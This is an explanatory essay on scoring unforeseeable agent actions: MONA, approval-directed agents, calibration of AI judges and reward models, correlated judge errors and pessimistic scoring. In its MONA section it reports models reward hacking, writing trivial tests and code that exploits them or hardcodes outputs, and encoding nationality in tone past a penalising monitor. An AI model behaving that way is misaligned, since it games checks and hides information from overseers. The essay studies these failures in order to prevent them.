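# How an overseer should score actions whose consequences it cannot predict

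## What does an overseer reward when it rewards foresight?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by trial and error. The program takes an action, receives a number that rates it, and changes so that actions with high numbers become more common. In a game, the rules can supply the number. For most other work, nobody knows how to write such a rule, so an overseer scores the program's actions during training. The overseer can be a person, an AI model or a combination of the two.

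An overseer can score each action by how useful it expects the action to be, without waiting to see what happens. This discourages the program being trained from learning long schemes that nobody understands, but it assumes the overseer can forecast. Sometimes the overseer has no idea where an action leads and must still decide what score to give it, if any. It is not yet settled which choice is best, and the choice affects both what the trained program can do and how far anyone can trust it.

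The program is the agent, and whatever it acts on is its environment. Murphy's (2024) book-length overview of the field, *Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard picture. At each step the agent is in some state *s*, and its policy (the rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed) selects an action *a*. A reward function then returns a number for that action in that state. The aim is a policy that maximises the expected sum of rewards over the whole run, so a step with no immediate reward can still be the right one if it makes a large reward possible later.

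Training has to get the credit for that later payment back to the earlier step. Suppose an agent makes three moves and only the last one pays, with a reward of 1. The state just before the last move then has a value of 1, where value means the rewards the agent can expect from there on. The second move leads into that state, so it earns credit for the value although its own reward was 0, and the first move earns credit in the same way for leading to the second. Designers often shrink the credit at each step back by a discount factor γ. With γ = 0.9 the second move is worth 0.9 and the first 0.81. In symbols, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action that maximises

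$$r(s_i, a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[v(s_{i+1})]$$

where *r* is the reward for the present step and *v* is the value of the state that comes next. Much of the method's power comes from the second term. Nobody has to tell the agent that the first move was good, or understand why it was.

### Reward hacking

The same term does harm when the reward is slightly wrong. Reward hacking means getting a high reward through behaviour the designer does not want. *MONA*, a Google DeepMind paper (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), divides it into two kinds. In a single-step hack, one undesired action is enough to earn the high reward, while a multi-step hack requires a combination of at least two actions.

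The main example is a language model that first writes test cases for a programming problem and then writes code to pass them. The first step earns reward for tests that are valid and correct, but not for tests that cover the problem well. The second step earns reward for each test the code passes. So the model can write ten correct tests that all have the same answer, and then write code that always returns that answer. This is a multi-step hack because the weak tests earn no extra reward unless the code exploits them, and the code would fail proper tests. The model can also hack in a single step, by writing code that recognises each test input and prints the expected output from a list.

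Farquhar and colleagues expect multi-step hacks to be much harder to catch than single-step ones. Each test in the example is correct, so a reviewer who checks them one by one finds nothing wrong. Early steps can also spoil the evaluation of later ones, as they do here, or lead to situations no human has seen before.

### MONA

The method that gives the paper its name, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, removes the term that carries later rewards back to earlier actions and puts an overseer's forecast in its place. At each step, training favours the action that maximises

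$$r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a)$$

Here $r_I$ is the immediate reward and $r_A$ is the approval, also called the foresight reward, which is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. The optimization is short-sighted because nothing that happens after a step can raise that step's score, so any foresight the agent acquires has to come from the overseer. In *MONA*, a blog post about the paper, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call this "foresight via reward", as opposed to "foresight via optimization".

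In the test-writing example, ordinary training lets the reward for passing code also reinforce writing the easy tests that made passing possible. Under MONA, the reward for the tests depends only on what the overseer thinks of them as tests, and the reward for the code reinforces only writing the code, so training doesn't encourage the agent to coordinate the two.

All of this requires that approval not depend on what the action actually led to. If the overseer adjusted its score after watching the outcome, the later reward would again influence the score for the earlier action. Within that limit, the overseer can put as much effort as it likes into judging the action. It can ask the agent to explain itself, run a prediction market, commission months of research on the likely consequences or consult another language model. Farquhar and colleagues rank several such designs by how much they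 rely on outcomes. When they computed approval by playing the episode forward with a frozen model, the reward hacking returned.

The evidence that the method works comes from small experiments. In the test-writing task the team trained a Gemini 1.5 Flash model both ways with exactly the same rewards. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored higher on the tests the model wrote for itself and much worse on a separate set of good tests. MONA did the reverse. (The team had prompted the model to be a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve, and thinks that this affected what the model explored.)

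In a second task, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewrite alone. The team built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through the tone of the rewrite, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor that penalised any hint of nationality caught almost none of this. With MONA, the model was about as accurate as possible without knowing the nationality, and changing the nationality on the application barely affected its decisions.

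These results are stronger evidence about the short-sighted half of the method than about the approval half. The overseer's forecast covered little more than whether tests were correct in one task, and whether a summary gave away nationality in the other. The team once flipped the sign of the monitor's penalty by accident, so that training rewarded mentions of nationality, but the ordinary agent still kept nationality out of the text and encoded it in the tone. Neither task required the overseer to forecast the value of a plan it had never seen before. The approval half has been studied less, although Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, has begun to test approval that a model learns from data.

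MONA does not prevent single-step hacks. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has no incentive to control any later state or reward, but it still has an incentive to control the approval it gets now, for instance by making a human rater believe that an action will turn out well. Even without an incentive to control later states, a series of steps that each look best to the overseer could add up to a harmful scheme. The agent will also not learn strategies that are very good but incomprehensible, which is the drawback that matters most here.

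### Approval-directed agents

In developing MONA, Farquhar and colleagues drew on Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who had described approval-directed agents about a decade earlier, in 2014. Christiano imagined an agent called Arthur and a human overseer called Hugh. Arthur estimates how Hugh would rate each available action if he thought about it at length. It then takes the action with the highest expected rating, without judging for itself which outcome would be best.

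Christiano acknowledged that Arthur's decisions can be no better than the weaker of Arthur's and Hugh's abilities allows, because Arthur takes an action only if it looks good to both. In chess, for example, Arthur would not play a strong move if Hugh would miss its point. In return, Christiano expected milder failures than from an agent given an explicit goal, which may work capably against its user if the designer gets the goal slightly wrong. An overseer who rates carelessly gets a careless agent.

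The cap is less strict than it may sound. Judging a plan is usually easier than inventing one, so an overseer can approve plans it would never have thought of. An agent can also work faster and on a larger scale than any person. Farquhar and colleagues argue on these grounds that MONA can exceed human performance, which is harder to do with imitation (training an agent to act as a demonstrator would). But the overseer still has to see why a plan is useful before rewarding it.

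Christiano also considered a case in which Arthur is deciding whether to drive over a bridge. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will hold. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur crosses, however bad a collapse would be. Scores therefore have to reflect what is at stake as well as which action is best. This is fairly easy to fix when Hugh knows whether the bridge will hold, but it is much less clear what he should do when he doesn't know either.

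### Move 37

The best-known case of experts misjudging an action comes from the board game Go. In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world. AlphaGo played move 37 of the second game, which looked so odd that professional commentators took it for a mistake. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that about a hundred moves later, the stone was in exactly the right place for AlphaGo to win. Google DeepMind's project page, *AlphaGo*, gives the move a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played.

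AlphaGo could find such a move because no overseer scored its moves one at a time. It first learned from human games, then played a huge number of games against versions of itself, and training reinforced whatever won. If professionals had scored each move before play continued, they would presumably have given Move 37 a low score, and training would have pushed the program away from it. Farquhar and colleagues themselves think the move would be difficult, if not impossible, to reach with MONA.

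Go has a perfect reward, because the rules determine who won and no sequence of moves can produce a false win. Success in Go therefore doesn't show that overseers should trust strange moves from strong systems in general. Where the reward may be faulty, Farquhar and colleagues give two possible explanations for an incomprehensible strategy. It may be a good strategy that humans never discovered, or a bad one that is wrongly rewarded because it has led to a situation the designer never considered. They add that humans cannot in general be relied on to tell which has happened, or even to notice that the question arises.

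Not all the surprising moves in the match were good. Two games after Move 37, Lee played an unexpected move, and AlphaGo answered with a series of apparent blunders that really were blunders. A spectator could not have told which moves to trust from their strangeness alone.

An action is unforeseeable, in the sense that matters here, when the overseer cannot predict its consequences well enough to rank it against the alternatives. The overseer has four broad policies to choose from:

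- Default pessimism: it scores the action lower the less sure it is of the action's value.
- Abstention: it gives no score when it is too unsure, and may pass the action to a slower or better-informed overseer.
- Demanding a justification: it asks the agent for an explanation or argument along with the action, and may use that in the score.
- Deferring to outcomes: it scores the action only after seeing, or simulating, what the action led to.

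The last of these gives up the restriction that MONA depends on, at least in part.

### A worked example

An invented example lets us compare the policies using numbers. An agent must speed up a database task that runs every night. It can add an index, a lookup structure that saves the database from reading every row. The overseer has seen this action many times, so we label it F, for familiar. The agent can instead rewrite the task in a way the overseer has never seen, which we label N, for novel. It can also do nothing.

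The overseer forecasts the value of each action, where doing nothing has a value of 0. The standard deviation measures how far the true value is likely to be from the forecast.

| Action | What the overseer expects | Mean value | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| F: add an index | A modest, reliable gain | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| N: unknown rewrite | Works with probability 0.8 (value 0.9); silently loses data with probability 0.2 (value −0.35) | 0.65 | 0.50 |
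| Do nothing | No change | 0 | 0 |

The mean for N is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × (−0.35) = 0.65. Success is 0.25 above that mean and data loss is 1.00 below it, so the variance is 0.8 × 0.25² + 0.2 × 1.00² = 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.5.

Suppose the immediate reward is zero for all three actions, since the task does not run until night. Only approval then distinguishes them. An overseer that scores each action by its mean forecast gives N 0.65 and F 0.60, so training pushes the agent towards the rewrite. The margin of 0.05 is a tenth of N's standard deviation, so a small change in how the overseer accounts for its uncertainty can reverse the order.

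If the rewrite silently loses data, the task still finishes early and reports no error, so anyone who judges it by running time will see a success either way. The 0.2 reflects the overseer's uncertainty, not chance in the database. The rewrite either drops rows or it does not, and someone with enough time and skill could find out by reading the code.

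## What makes an action unforeseeable, and can an overseer tell?

In the database example, the overseer has seen nothing like the unknown rewrite, cannot predict its consequences, does not know why it would work, and could lose data by approving it. These problems often occur together, but any one of them can occur without the rest.

| Property | Meaning | An action with this property only |
|---|---|---|
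| Unfamiliar | Unlike the actions the overseer has seen before | Giving checkmate in a solved chess endgame, with the pieces on squares where the overseer has never seen them |
| Unforeseeable | Too hard to predict to be ranked against the alternatives | Sending a late-paying customer the polite reminder instead of the blunt one, when the overseer has seen thousands of both and can't say which will work better on this customer |
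| Not understood | The overseer cannot explain why the action works | Restarting a server every Sunday, which has stopped it slowing down for years, though nobody knows why |
| Risky | A serious loss is possible | Betting a month's wages at roulette, where anyone can work out the odds and see that keeping the money is better |

An overseer that confuses these will be cautious about the wrong actions. It might mark down the Sunday restart because nobody can explain why it works, even though it works reliably, and pass the payment reminder without scrutiny because it looks routine.

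Whether an action is unforeseeable also depends on who is judging it and when. Farquhar and colleagues note that people could see after the game that Move 37 was brilliant. A stronger overseer, or the same one with more time, can sometimes foresee consequences that seemed impossible to predict at first.

### Ignorance, chance and unnoticed gaps

An overseer can fail to predict an outcome because it depends on chance, like the roll of a die, or because the overseer lacks a fact that somebody could find out. Statisticians use the word epistemic for uncertainty that more knowledge would remove.

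Chance averages out when the odds are known. If the polite reminder works on 40% of customers, a score based on that figure will be about right over a few hundred of them. The overseer's doubt about the rewrite doesn't average out, because if the code drops rows, it drops them every night, and the forecast of 0.65 is too high each time.

Human preference data mix two kinds of uncertainty. Some raters disagree about a pair of answers because their tastes differ, and collecting more ratings will not make them agree. In other cases, the system that learns from the ratings has seen too few answers of that sort, and more ratings would help. A large spread in the ratings is therefore, by itself, poor evidence that an action is unforeseeable.

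An overseer can also fail to notice that it doesn't know something. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 language models 200 multiple-choice questions and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. Fifty of the questions had unknowable answers, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day. The others required spatial reasoning, exact arithmetic or recall of a particular word from a well-known book.

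The team graded the stated probabilities with the Brier score, the squared gap between the probability and the result. An answer given an 80% probability scores 0.04 if it is right and 0.64 if it is wrong, so lower is better. Guessing at random among four options and always stating 25% scores 0.1875 on average. Five of the 15 models did worse. The best two scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer who had internet access and one minute per question.

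On the unknowable questions, the models tended to give 25% as their confidence, and the better ones were right more often than that, so these questions did not cause the overconfidence. Even Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which had the worst score, was slightly underconfident on them. It was severely overconfident on the spatial and word-recall questions, where a model can mistake a wrong answer for knowledge. Models can evidently recognise a gap in their knowledge when the question makes it obvious. A side effect that nobody has thought of is not obvious in that way, and is more worrying for an overseer.

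### No action is fully understood

It would be convenient if an overseer could tell which actions it understands. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI alignment, suggested something like this to Christiano in an online discussion. He asked why the overseer shouldn't give low approval to any action whose rationale it cannot see. The overseer would not have to be able to state a reason, but it would have to see for itself that the action was good.

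Christiano doubted that actions could be sorted by whether we understand their consequences. Any action has many consequences that we understand and many that we don't, and we cannot rule out the ones we don't. An overseer that reviews a routine action, such as adding an index to a database, knows that it will speed up reading and slow down writing, but probably not whether it will break a script that a colleague wrote years ago. Christiano's own example was an agent that defends a computer network. An overseer can watch every bit that crosses the network and learn almost nothing, because a harmless-looking sequence can do great damage.

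There is a natural reply to this. The overseer only has to rank the action against the alternatives, so it can ignore every consequence they share. Split the value *V* of an action into a part *K* that the overseer can foresee and a part *U* that it cannot. The difference between actions *a* and *b* is then

$$V(a) - V(b) = [K(a) - K(b)] + [U(a) - U(b)]$$

and whatever the two unknown parts have in common cancels. How much this helps depends on how closely the unknowns move together. If σ is the standard deviation of each action's value and ρ is the correlation between them, the standard deviation of the difference is

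$$\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2 - 2\rho\,\sigma_a\sigma_b}$$

Suppose the agent offers two versions of the rewrite that differ in one line. Each has a standard deviation of 0.50, but nearly everything that could go wrong with one would also go wrong with the other, so suppose their correlation ρ is 0.99. The standard deviation of the difference is then only 0.07. If one version looks better by 0.2, the overseer can rank the two with some confidence while having little idea how good either is.

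The reply that shared unknowns cancel helps much less with the choice between the rewrite and the index. Their standard deviations are 0.50 and 0.05, so even with perfect correlation, the difference between them would have a standard deviation of 0.45, nine times the 0.05 gap between their forecasts. Most of what the overseer doesn't know about the rewrite concerns the rewrite alone. Unknowns generally cancel best between similar actions, but an unfamiliar action is usually compared with familiar ones.

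The reply also assumes that the unseen differences are no more likely to favour one action than the other. Dai came close to relying on this when he proposed that the overseer ask how much it would approve of the action if it had thought of it itself. The overseer would sometimes miss a bad consequence, but it would also do so in its own decisions. Christiano answered that people who make sophisticated decisions normally know why those decisions work, unless they were lucky or found them with a very powerful search. Training an agent is also a search, and it can leave the agent with knowledge that the overseer lacks. It favours whatever the overseer scores highly, including actions that score highly only because the overseer missed something.

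I would not conclude from Christiano's objection that overseers cannot rank actions.

Foreseeability comes in degrees, and an overseer comparing dissimilar actions needs some estimate of how uncertain it is about each.

### How to measure an overseer's uncertainty

Much of the work on this concerns reward models. A reward model is a program that learns from people's choices between pairs of responses and then gives any new response a score *r*. Training usually assumes that a person prefers response *a* to response *b* with probability

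$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

so equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 1 means about a 73% chance. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison by researchers at ETH Zurich, describes the main ways to attach an uncertainty to such a score.

The most common method is to train several reward models, called an ensemble, and measure how much they disagree. Suppose five models give the index 0.55, 0.60, 0.60, 0.60 and 0.65, and give the rewrite 0, 0.55, 0.80, 0.90 and 1.00. The means are 0.60 and 0.65, as before, and the standard deviations are about 0.04 and 0.40. Adding the same constant to all of a model's scores changes none of its predicted choices, so two models can give very different scores and still predict the same choices. *RewardUQ* therefore adds a term to the training that keeps the scores centred on zero. A variant that needs less compute uses one model and runs it several times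 with random parts switched off.

Another approach measures how far an action lies from known cases. A language model turns each response into a list of numbers, *z*, and similar responses get similar lists. A matrix *H* records how much the training comparisons varied in each direction, plus a small constant. The uncertainty is then

$$u = \sqrt{z^\top H^{-1} z}$$

Suppose the list has just two numbers, and *H* has 100 on its diagonal for the first direction and 1 for the second, because the training data hardly varied in the second direction. A response at (1, 0) then has an uncertainty of 0.1, and a response at (0, 1) has an uncertainty of 1. This uncertainty reflects only strangeness that the list captures. A rewrite that drops rows will have low uncertainty if its numbers are much the same as those of a thousand sound rewrites.

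When the overseer is an AI judge (a language model that reads responses and gives a verdict), there are two simpler ways to estimate its confidence. One is to ask the judge how confident it is. The other is to ask for the verdict several times, with some randomness in the wording it produces, and count how often the verdicts agree. If seven out of ten agree, the confidence is 70%, but a judge that makes the same mistake every time would get 100%.

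### Calibration on unfamiliar inputs

A judge is well calibrated if it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident, and likewise at other levels. To measure this, researchers commonly group the verdicts by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps. The result is the expected calibration error, which is zero for a perfectly calibrated judge.

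Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, compared stated confidence and repeated verdicts with a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts from the judge's internal activity whether its verdict is correct. They trained the probes on one collection of comparisons and then tried all the methods on two benchmarks that the probes had not seen. These are the calibration errors for one of their judges, Llama 70B:

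| Method | Same collection as the probe's training (objective tasks) | JudgeBench (new, harder) | RewardBench (new, easier) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.131 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| Agreement among ten verdicts (majority) | 0.202 | 0.224 | 0.041 |
| Linear probe | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.067 |

The probe's error tripled on the harder benchmark, though it remained the lowest of the three. On the easier one, the probe came last because it was too cautious. Radharapu and colleagues point out that stated confidence looks good on the easier benchmark partly because the judges are usually right, so their overconfidence adds little error. An overseer could draw the wrong lesson from such a test, since it is weak evidence of how the same judge will behave on hard cases.

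*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, also finds that models are overconfident on average, more so on hard tasks, but underconfident on the easiest ones. *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports calibration errors of 39 to 47 percentage points for GPT-4o as a judge, depending on how the researchers obtained its confidence.

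All of these judges assessed finished answers. Process reward models come closer to giving a foresight reward, because they score each step of an unfinished solution, and one can read the score as the chance of reaching the right answer from there. In *Know What You Don't Know*, Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025) checked such forecasts by having the language model that wrote each partial solution to a mathematics problem finish it many times, and counting how often it succeeded.

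The forecasts were too optimistic, and usually more so on unfamiliar problems. For solutions from five of the six models tested, the calibration error was higher on hard problems from the AIME competition than on MATH500, a set similar to the forecaster's training data. For one of those models, R1-Qwen-7B, it rose from 0.11 to 0.51. When the team used the raw scores to decide how many attempts to make at each AIME problem, up to 64, the system made little more than one.

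Park and colleagues largely fixed this by retraining the last part of the forecaster on 500 problems from the MATH training set to predict a range of likely success rates. Its error on AIME fell from 0.51 to 0.07, although the retraining used no AIME problems. This is the most encouraging result here for overseers that must forecast. However, R1-Qwen-7B got only about 14% of its AIME attempts right, so a forecaster that had only learned to predict lower success rates on hard problems would also have improved a lot. Park and colleagues warn that this kind of measure can give a good score to a forecaster that predicts the same average for every case.

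For reward models the evidence is less clear. *RewardUQ* trained four types on up to 273,000 comparisons and found that none was best throughout. The choice of starting model mattered more than the method. Methods that leave the underlying language model fixed did better when they started from a model already tuned for scoring responses. Calibration errors were below 0.1 in the two model sizes examined closely. The paper did not test what happens once an agent trains against these scores and starts to produce responses unlike those in the data.

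An overseer's training also affects whether it can tell that an action is unforeseeable. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) found that rewarding a language model only for correct answers to one set of questions worsened its calibration on six other datasets. Rewarding it for accurate confidence as well improved calibration on those datasets without reducing accuracy.

### Shared errors

Disagreement among overseers is a useful warning only if they make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues tested this in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained five language models from scratch that differed only in their random seed, and made five reward models from each, giving 25 for every task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on data like the training data. They disagreed much more on the responses of a language model trained to score highly with one of them, especially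 if they came from different original models.

So disagreement between the reward models reflected some of the unfamiliarity, and averaging over an ensemble helped. In one summarisation test, a larger reward model scored summaries picked by an ensemble higher than the starting model's 90% of the time, compared with 85% for summaries picked by a single reward model. The ensemble's members came from separate original models; when they shared one, the figure was 87%.

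But the members of an ensemble also shared some flaws. In a dialogue task, lists made up about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data. After training against the ensemble, about half of the agent's answers were lists. Summaries doubled in length in one task, and in another, where the reward was for factual accuracy, they became short and left out figures. Every member of the ensemble gave these changes higher scores, so comparing the scores did not reveal the problem. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to register uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. They suggest exploring measures of uncertainty that account for distance from the data.

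The problem persists in current AI judges. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied a panel of ten, made from five small open models with two prompts each, on 1,133 pairs of responses with known answers. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.206. A standard formula converts *n* judges with an average error correlation of ρ into an equivalent number of independent ones:

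$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

For this panel the result is 3.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) uses a similar calculation and finds that its nine judges amount to about 2.2 effective votes. All nine were wrong on 51 items, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one.

Better judges did not solve this. Hossain and colleagues also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right on 91–93% of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. Using models from different companies barely helped, since their errors were about as correlated as those of different Gemini models.

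Mixing strong and weak judges did make their errors more independent. The errors of a frontier judge and a small open one had a correlation of only 0.07, and a mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges. However, the panel's majority verdict had an accuracy of 91.5%, compared with 93.3% for the three frontier judges. An overseer might reasonably take its score from the strong judges and use the weaker ones to decide how much to doubt that score, although Hossain and colleagues did not test this arrangement.

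### A familiarity score

A proposal from an online alignment discussion would build doubt about human labels into how a system learns from them. Each situation gets a familiarity score, which is high if humans can understand the situation quickly and fully. The system relies on human labels where familiarity is high. Where familiarity is moderate, it studies cases in which people changed their minds after careful thought. Where familiarity is low, it assumes that some labels are wrong in ways that even careful thought would not reveal, and it tries to identify them by extending the pattern from the moderate cases.

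The proposer did not expect this to work as stated. Another participant objected that the system would need good assumptions about which judgements are correct before it could generalize to cases nobody can check. It isn't clear what "correct" means in those cases, since nobody can have a person think about a question for 500 years. The proposal also relies on familiarity, so the system would still treat labels for a routine action with a hidden flaw as reliable.

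*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) supports the objection by proving that no method can guarantee good calibration on a new task from unlabelled examples alone, unless it makes further assumptions about how the new task relates to the old one. For example, a judge's verdicts might be right a quarter of the time in one new kind of case and three quarters of the time in another that looks exactly the same. Without labels from the new cases, any method must give the same confidence in both, so its confidence is off by at least 0.25 in one of them.

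Methods that do offer guarantees make such assumptions. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) puts an interval around each reward and sets its width so that the intervals cover a chosen share of a set of test cases. The guarantee holds for a new case only if that case is exchangeable with the test cases, which roughly means that it could as easily have been one of them. Unfamiliar actions often don't meet this condition.

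A few labelled examples from a new task can help correct a judge's confidence on that task. Afrin and Shihab used 13 judges and eight tasks, from arithmetic to summarisation, to test whether a confidence correction fitted on one task still worked on another. In the 448 main tests, a common two-parameter correction made the confidence worse 34% of the time, while a simpler correction made it worse 13% of the time. Fitting the simpler correction to just 16 labelled examples from the new task lowered that rate to 9% and gave the largest average improvement. Most of the judges were small and each task had only 40 items, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

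In those tests, each label recorded whether an answer was correct, which is often easy to check. An overseer forecasting the value of actions needs labels that record how similar actions turned out, and someone has to run, simulate or investigate those actions to get the labels.

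## Should an unpredictable action get a low score by default?

Labels like these are expensive, so an overseer will often have to score an action with only a forecast and a rough idea of how wrong it might be. Default pessimism lowers the score by an amount that grows with the possible error. The usual rule is

$$\text{score}(a) = \mu(a) - k\,\sigma(a)$$

where μ is the mean forecast for the action, σ is its standard deviation, and *k* is a number that the designer chooses. With *k* = 0 the overseer ignores its uncertainty. In the database example the scores are:

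| *k* | F: add an index | N: unknown rewrite | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 0.53 | −0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.35 | 0 |

N scores 0.05 higher than F at *k* = 0 but loses 0.45 more than F for each unit of *k*, so it scores higher only if *k* is below about 0.11. Above *k* = 1.3, N scores below doing nothing. At *k* = 2 its score is −0.35, which is what the overseer thinks the rewrite is worth if it loses data. A larger *k* would put the score below the value of the worst outcome the overseer has in mind.

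Some methods deduct a multiple of the variance, σ², instead. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show where this comes from. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is training against a reward model.) They imagine an adversary who can make the overseer's beliefs about an action gloomier but pays for each change, at a price *c*. The resulting score is

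$$-c \,\log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/c}\right]$$

If changes are heavily penalized, this score is close to the mean. If they are not penalized, it is the worst possible value. If the beliefs form a bell curve, it is exactly μ − σ²/(2*c*). The rewrite has only two outcomes, so its distribution is far from a bell curve, and at *c* = 0.1 the exact formula gives −0.19 while the variance rule gives −0.60. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance rule as a default, because ensembles of reward models are too small to show the shape of the distribution. With five members, even the variance estimate has a relative error of about 71%.

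### Why uncertainty should cost anything

The mean forecast for the rewrite already includes the 20% chance of data loss, so deducting points for that risk seems to count it twice. If losing data is worse than −0.35, the overseer should correct the forecast.

A better reason for the deduction is that the agent searches for high scores. Suppose it tries 100 different rewrites, each truly worth 0.2, and the overseer's forecast for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. The largest of 100 such errors averages about 2.5 standard deviations, or 1.25, so the best-looking rewrite gets a forecast of about 1.45 and easily beats the index. With *k* = 2.5, the deduction would bring its score back down to about 0.2.

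An overseer that knew its forecasts were this noisy could move each one towards the typical value of a rewrite, and then wouldn't need a penalty. The penalty is a cruder protection for overseers that don't make this adjustment well. Park and colleagues found that forecasts of success were too optimistic on hard, unfamiliar problems, which suggests that many overseers don't adjust well.

The mathematics alone does not settle whether uncertainty should lower a score. Hahami and colleagues also start from a Bayesian model in which the probability that an action is the right one rises exponentially with its reward. Averaging over the uncertainty gives the same formula with the signs flipped, so uncertainty raises an action's score. This bonus suits an agent that can learn by trying actions that do little harm if they fail, but it would be a bad idea where one mistake can lose the data.

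### Low compared with what?

Most training methods respond only to how an action compares with others that the agent tried in the same situation. In a widely used method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the agent produces several responses to one prompt, and the push towards each response is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{s}$$

where $\bar r$ is the average score in the group and *s* is the standard deviation of the scores. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* gives an example in which a user asks for a brief tip. A concise, useful answer scores 8. A padded answer full of buzzwords, which the reward model has no good basis for judging, scores 20. The average of the four responses is 9, so training pushes the agent slightly away from the good answer (−0.15) and strongly towards the padded one (+1.66).

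Suppose the agent working on the database samples the index three times and the rewrite once. The push towards the rewrite is +1.73 with *k* = 0 and −1.73 with *k* = 1. These are equal in size because the method divides by the spread of the scores, even though the rewrite leads by only 0.05 at *k* = 0 and trails by 0.40 at *k* = 1. In this group, it matters only whether *k* is above or below 0.11.

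If all four samples are rewrites and the overseer is equally unsure about each, the penalty lowers every score and the group average by the same amount. It then cancels out, and training favours whichever rewrite looks best. The penalty therefore protects against unfamiliar actions only while the agent still samples familiar ones. A designer could avoid this by adding a fixed alternative, such as doing nothing, to every group.

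The same paper proposes reducing an uncertain response's effect on training instead of lowering its score. It multiplies $A_i$ by a weight that is near 1 when the reward model is confident and near 0 when it is not, so an uncertain response has little influence whether its score is high or low. This is closer to abstaining than to pessimism. The reported experiments tested how accurately the reward model predicts ratings on the half of cases where it is most confident, but not whether an agent trained this way hacks its reward less.

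The overseer should also score inaction. In the example, inaction got 0 because the nightly task runs safely as it is. But suppose the database is growing, and there is a 20% chance that the task will soon run into the working day, an outcome worth −1. Doing nothing then has a mean of −0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.40, so at *k* = 1 it scores −0.60, well below the rewrite's 0.15.

One proposal from an online alignment discussion would always treat doing nothing as acceptable. People would be responsible for keeping the AI out of jobs where inaction is dangerous, such as driving a car or running an electric grid. The proposer recognised that such an AI might never act, and wanted it to be able to gather evidence or ask a person when a promising plan looked doubtful.

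### An agent that plans for the worst

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) makes the most developed formal case for pessimism, and its setup includes someone the agent can ask. It describes an idealised agent with a large collection of world models. Each model is a complete hypothesis about what the agent will observe, and what reward it will get, after any series of actions. The agent gives each model a probability, which it updates as evidence comes in.

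Before acting, the agent goes down the list from the most probable model and keeps models until together they cover more than a chosen share β of its belief, such as 95%. It judges every plan by its value in the worst of these models, and follows the plan that does best by that standard:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_\beta} V_\nu(\pi)$$

Here π is a plan, ν is a world model, $\mathcal{M}_\beta$ is the set of models the agent kept, and *V* is the expected reward, with later rewards discounted.

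In the database example, the agent has one model in which the rewrite is sound (probability 0.8) and one in which it drops rows (0.2). With β = 0.75, the agent keeps only the first model, values the rewrite at 0.9 and chooses it. With β = 0.95, it keeps both models, so the rewrite's worst case is −0.35 and the agent adds the index instead. A low β can make the agent more reckless than an overseer that uses the mean, because the agent completely ignores the less likely model.

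At any step, the agent can ask a mentor, either a person or a program already known to be safe, to choose the action. To decide whether to ask, the agent randomly draws one world model and one guess about the mentor's behaviour, according to their probabilities, and uses them to calculate the value the mentor would achieve. It asks if this value exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin. It also asks whenever every plan has a worst-case value of zero, the lowest possible in this framework.

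Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the first to cause an event that has not happened before. The proof uses a twin of the true world. The twin behaves exactly like the true world until the event *E* happens, and after that every reward is zero. As long as *E* has not happened, no observation can tell the two apart, so evidence never makes the twin less probable relative to the truth. If β is high enough, the twin stays among the models that the agent considers. Any plan that brings about *E* at once then has a worst-case value of zero, and the agent either finds something better or asks the mentor. The probability that it ever causes *E* first is at most

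$$\frac{1-\beta}{w_E}$$

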